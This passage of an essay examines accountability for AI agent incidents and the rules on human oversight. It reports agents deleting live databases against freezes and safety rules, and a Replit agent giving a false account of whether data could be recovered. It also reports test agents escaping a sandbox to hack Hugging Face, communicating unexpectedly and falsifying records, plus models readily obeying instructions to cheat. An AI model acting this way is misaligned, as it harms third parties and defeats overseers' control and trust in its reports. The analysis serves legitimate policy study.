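A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat. The dial may exaggerate the effect, since turning it even slightly away from accuracy counted as partial cheating. But the pattern remained when the researchers changed the labels and when they measured how far the reported numbers differed from the real ones.

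People usually instruct today's agents in ordinary language, which seems to tempt them to cheat less than the dial does. When 390 participants wrote instructions, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, by the participants' own account. There was no clear evidence that participants asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people. But about half of the human agents refused instructions to cheat fully, even though they would have earned more by complying, while the AI models overwhelmingly obeyed. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

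These results are a reason not to rely only on the person who gave the instruction. A manager who earns a bonus for clearing overdue invoices has little reason to look closely when the agent marks disputed ones as settled. A company could assign approval to someone who does not share in the bonus, as it might already do for large payments by human clerks.

### What the rules require

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, calls it the first governance framework designed specifically for agents that plan and act on their own. The framework advises organisations on limiting risks in advance, making people "meaningfully accountable", using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. According to JD Supra's *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)*, organisations should allocate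 responsibilities clearly and set points at which people approve the agent's actions. Fintech News Singapore reports that the regulator also warned of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable before.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people at a distance from their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

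An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary accounts agent would probably not count as high-risk.

The EU's rules cover information, competence and power fairly well, but neither article sets a minimum time for a review. A company could train its overseer, provide a stop button and still send that person more requests than anyone could consider. A regulator who wants to know whether the oversight works should ask how many requests each person handles and how many bad ones they catch.

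### Should a person approve every irreversible action?

The best argument for having a person approve irreversible actions is that the person who gave an instruction may be the only one who knows what it was meant to cover. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined in its earlier test, the automatic check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. An employee also knows things that aren't in the agent's records, and can phone a supplier whose voice they recognise. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

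Irreversible actions also seemed to be rare in Anthropic's February study, so limiting approval to them would reduce supervisors' fatigue. But the share depends on the work. Most payments an accounts agent makes are hard to reverse, so its supervisor would still have to approve nearly all of them. A rule covering only payments to new or recently changed accounts would be far easier to follow properly.

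The case against relying on approval is that people often miss the bad action and feel confident anyway. The company can then cite the employee's click as evidence of human control, even if it designed the approval prompts badly and sent too many, so the approval would protect the company better than it protects the supplier.

Human approval is worth requiring for a small number of serious actions, but the company has to give the approver a real chance to refuse. An employee who had the old and new account numbers, time to phone the supplier and training in payment fraud can fairly be held accountable for not calling. If the employee lacked any of these, the company should answer for the approval as well as the payment.

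Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to find out how many agents one expert can oversee without getting too tired or making too many errors. Companies could measure this by adding harmless test frauds to their staff's real approval requests. Airport software already does this similarly, inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. In a large trial, researchers could randomly assign accounts departments to use an automatic check alone, human approval alone or both, and vary how many requests each person receives. The trial would have to last months, because attention may fall as people get used to the agent.

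Regulators would have good reason to require human approval if people kept catching most of the test frauds that the automatic check missed. In Anthropic's test, people caught only a few additional frauds. If that pattern continued, naming a human overseer would mainly determine who takes the blame.

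## Who has answered after real incidents?

Those who believe people always answer for their agents expect existing contracts, courts and regulators to hold whoever had control responsible. If they are right, there is less need for new institutions such as compulsory funds or legal standing for agents, but the case for such institutions is stronger if victims often go without an explanation or a remedy.

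Five questions help compare incidents. What had someone delegated to the agent? Which action went beyond that? Who explained the action? Who paid for the damage or repaired it? What could third parties do about it?

### Replit's agent and a deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, spent 12 days building software with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. On the ninth day he found that it had deleted a live company database, according to Tom's Hardware. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", so the agent was supposed to change nothing, but it still had the access it needed to make changes.

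The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually anyway, and suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or not known what was possible. If he had believed the agent, he might not have tried to recover the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave the public explanation. He wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He said Replit had begun to separate development databases from those used by live products, and was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

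This is a fairly good result for existing institutions, since Lemkin got a response within days and did not have to sue. But he had complained in public and the press had noticed, and a customer with no audience might have waited much longer. Replit also chose the remedy and promised to investigate itself, so no independent forum judged its explanation.

Accounts of an incident can get even basic facts wrong. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data.

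### PocketOS and divided control

The deletion of PocketOS's production database in April 2026, which Brinsa described, resembles the Replit case, but control was divided among more companies. Replit ran both the agent and the system that should have protected the database, so it could hardly blame another supplier. In the PocketOS case, the agent's maker could blame the exposed access token, PocketOS could blame the agent for breaking safety rules, both could blame the cloud platform for not requiring confirmation, and all three complaints could be true.

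PocketOS bore the loss first, as the deployer. Its contracts would determine whether it could pass any of the loss on to its suppliers, and software contracts often limit what a supplier has to pay. Any customers who lost records could complain to PocketOS without working out which company was most at fault.

### A place in a full fitness class

Axios reported in 2026 on an Australian incident in which an agent allegedly removed a customer from a full fitness class to make room for its user. This incident involved much less damage but a more vulnerable third party. The user had asked the agent to make a booking, which plainly did not include taking somebody else's place.

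The gym could restore the displaced customer's booking in a minute if it knew what had happened, but the customer might see only a cancellation and assume it was a system error. Suing over one class would cost far more than the class. A right to compensation is of little use here without a record of who changed the booking and a simple way to complain.

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 | Fitness class, 2026 |
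|---|---|---|---|
| What was delegated | Building software, followed by a freeze on changes | Coding work, under explicit safety rules | Getting a place in a full class |
| Action that exceeded it | Deleting a live database | Deleting the production database | Allegedly hacking the booking system and removing a customer |
| Who explained it | Replit's chief executive | Not established | Not established |
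| Who paid or repaired | Lemkin recovered the data; Replit promised a refund and added safeguards | PocketOS bore the loss first; final payment not established | Not established |
| Recourse for third parties | Could complain to Lemkin's company | Could complain to PocketOS | Could complain to the gym or make a claim against the user |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could hack. The agents broke out of a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Hundreds of agents took part, and Holtzclaw (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, puts the number at 700.

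According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but had not told them to leave the test or break into another company's servers. The agents therefore had permission to hack in general, but not to hack that company.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. The victim therefore provided the check that OpenAI's own system should have. A less capable victim might not have noticed, and OpenAI might have taken even longer to find out.

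OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Four days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had met OpenAI's executives and asked for several remedies. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million of computing power to help build cyber defences. OpenAI has since published a technical report and independent reports, which partly meet his request for details.

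Few victims could arrange such a meeting within days. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state of California says some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. Those employees can act only if somebody tells them their records were reached.

In one respect, accountability should be easy to assign here, because OpenAI developed the models, ran the agents and set the task, leaving no separate deployer or user to share the blame. It is harder to say whether the company should have expected what its agents did.

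### "Rogue" agents and a foreseeable attack

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue systems. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", and news reports often called the agents "rogue".

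Bonta said at a press conference that he rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, *Wall Street Journal*).

The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. "Rogue" is fair if it means that the agents did something OpenAI had not asked for, but misleading if it suggests that nobody could have expected or prevented the attack. An event can also be both unprecedented and foreseeable.

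California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this some support. Its contents page lists earlier activity in the same testing system. In May, agents used part of it in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage.

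However, warning signs are easier to recognise after a disaster. A court would need to know who at OpenAI saw the signs, what they understood at the time and what a careful company would have done. It would also have to decide how specifically OpenAI needed to foresee the harm. OpenAI could probably foresee that models trained to hack might attack something outside the test, even if it could not foresee an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

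If OpenAI ignored clear warnings, it deserves blame for the attack in the ordinary way, and there is no responsibility gap. If it took every reasonable precaution and the agents still found a way out, the attack would be a much better example of a harm for which nobody is fairly to blame.

### What California has to prove

The state relies on two areas of law. Bonta says OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public and its users about how safely it tested its models. He also says the company's conduct is a public nuisance, which in California law means roughly a harm or danger that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

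These claims avoid the problem of intent in hacking law because a practice can generally be unfair or misleading under the state's law even if the company meant no harm. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins raised the problem of intent about this attack.

Public nuisance may be the more difficult claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling that made paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in homes, because they had promoted it while knowing its dangers. That paint was still on the walls, but the attack on Hugging Face is over, so the state has to show a continuing danger to justify an order against OpenAI.

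That helps explain why the complaint emphasises other incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists several of the earlier cases in the complaint, including ones at the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems, a repository of software code. In another, agents obtained administrator access to important OpenAI systems.

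The figure of 80 is alarming but hard to interpret. It would mean OpenAI lost control in one test in 100 if it ran 8,000 comparable tests, but in one in 100,000 if it ran eight million. The number also depends on what OpenAI counts as a loss of control, which could range from an agent visiting a forbidden website to one attacking another company.

California is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct. The penalties are $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If each incident counted as one, eighty incidents would come to $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company misled, and a million people would bring the total to $2.5 billion.

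Civil penalties go to public authorities, so they would not compensate Hugging Face or the employees whose records the agents accessed. Even if the lawsuit holds OpenAI accountable, those victims would have to seek payment separately.

### OpenAI's reply

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue doing so.

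The company had announced some of its changes in August, including more isolated test environments, restricted internet access, tighter control over its models and more computing power for monitoring the models' written reasoning.

The point about other labs could help OpenAI if it shows that the company's precautions matched good industry practice. But it could also hurt OpenAI, because if every major lab has identified a danger, OpenAI knew about it too. A common practice can also be careless, as an American appeals court found in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). It held tugboat owners responsible for losses in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, even though radios were not yet standard equipment.

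In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. OpenAI did not make that claim about its agents in its reply. California's AB 316 now restricts that kind of defence.

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has explained itself properly. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI calls its effort "extensive and transparent". Publishing a report does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability if the company decides which questions to answer. An investigator needs the underlying records, especially because agents had falsified parts of some of them.

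### Which claims are established?

OpenAI accepts that its agents escaped from the test and entered Hugging Face's systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI's own report includes the earlier activity in May and July, though the significance of that activity is disputed.

California alleges that OpenAI admitted the 80 losses of control to the state. It also alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public and obstructed the investigation. The state makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for things a party believes but has not yet proved. No court has found that OpenAI broke the law.

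### Other official inquiries

In early August, before California acted, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's wrote to OpenAI. They told it to keep everything related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Iowa Attorney General said the group believed that OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe posed an imminent risk to their states.

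Later that month, Alabama opened an investigation and issued a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) names both OpenAI and its chief executive, and alleges a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". This allegation was made at the start of the investigation and is not a finding.

The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attack on Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews, says that the office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. California has made a similar complaint about OpenAI's voluntary disclosures.

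On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal cases that month. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the decision may slip into January. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Authority | Action | Latest reported step |
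|---|---|---|
| 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's | Told OpenAI to preserve evidence | Letter of August 2026 |
| Alabama attorney general | Investigation and subpoena | Announced on 24 August 2026 |
| California attorney general | Investigation, subpoenas and lawsuit | Filed suit on 16 November 2026; no ruling |
| European Commission | Requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic | Assessing replies on 6 December 2026; formal cases possible in December or January |

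The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. But *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Some argue that an exemption for research puts the tests outside the law.

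The exemption covers research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission might argue that a test no longer counts as exempt research once its agents attack real organisations. OpenAI could reply that it never planned a real-world test. If OpenAI's argument holds, a company could face less scrutiny under the Act for an experimental model than for a finished one, even though the experimental model may have fewer safeguards.

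A public-interest law nonprofit also sued OpenAI in California on 29 September, arguing that the company had failed to rein in agents it knew were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The suit lets someone other than the state bring the company before a judge, but it does not guarantee victims any money.

### Why famous incidents can mislead

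These four incidents became public because a victim complained, a company disclosed something or a journalist took an interest. The typical agent probably does less damage than they suggest, since few people report a harmless mistake. Companies may also answer for damage less often than these cases suggest, because publicity gives a company a reason to apologise and a regulator a reason to investigate.

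Many other incidents may receive much less attention. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups sued five AI companies. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) refers to reports that companies were investigating thousands of possible attacks and losses of control. It lists an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These are allegations by groups that want a court to restrain the companies, and they do not show how often agents cause harm.

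The same complaint quotes Anthropic's November 2026 warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Relying on compensation alone is therefore a problem, because even a company that fully accepts responsibility may be unable to pay.

The four incidents still show what is possible. Replit's response shows that a company can explain and repair a failure without a new law. The attack on Hugging Face shows that authorities can identify a responsible company and start proceedings even when agents acted without human direction. Neither case gives much reason to think that agents need legal standing, because everyone knew which company to approach. The fitness class incident suggests that existing law may offer no practical remedy to a stranger with a small loss.

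### Rulings and data that would help

A judgment in California's case could establish whether a company has to answer for attacks by agents it was only testing, and what it should have foreseen. A European decision could determine whether the research exemption applies. But OpenAI and the state might settle without any admission, as companies and regulators often do. OpenAI might then change its practices and pay a large sum, but the legal question would remain open.

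A lawsuit over an agent's action, brought by a third party with no contract, would be even more useful. If such people could win compensation at a reasonable cost, especially when several companies shared control, existing law would look much stronger. If they lost because they could not prove which company was at fault, there would be a good argument for compulsory insurance or a rule that made one company pay first.

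Regulators could also require companies to report every serious incident, along with the number of runs in which one could have occurred. Researchers could then ask the same five questions about a random sample of these incidents, including ones that never reached the press. They should record how long victims waited for an explanation and how much of their loss they recovered. OpenAI's 80 cases would be a good place to start if the company or a court released the details.
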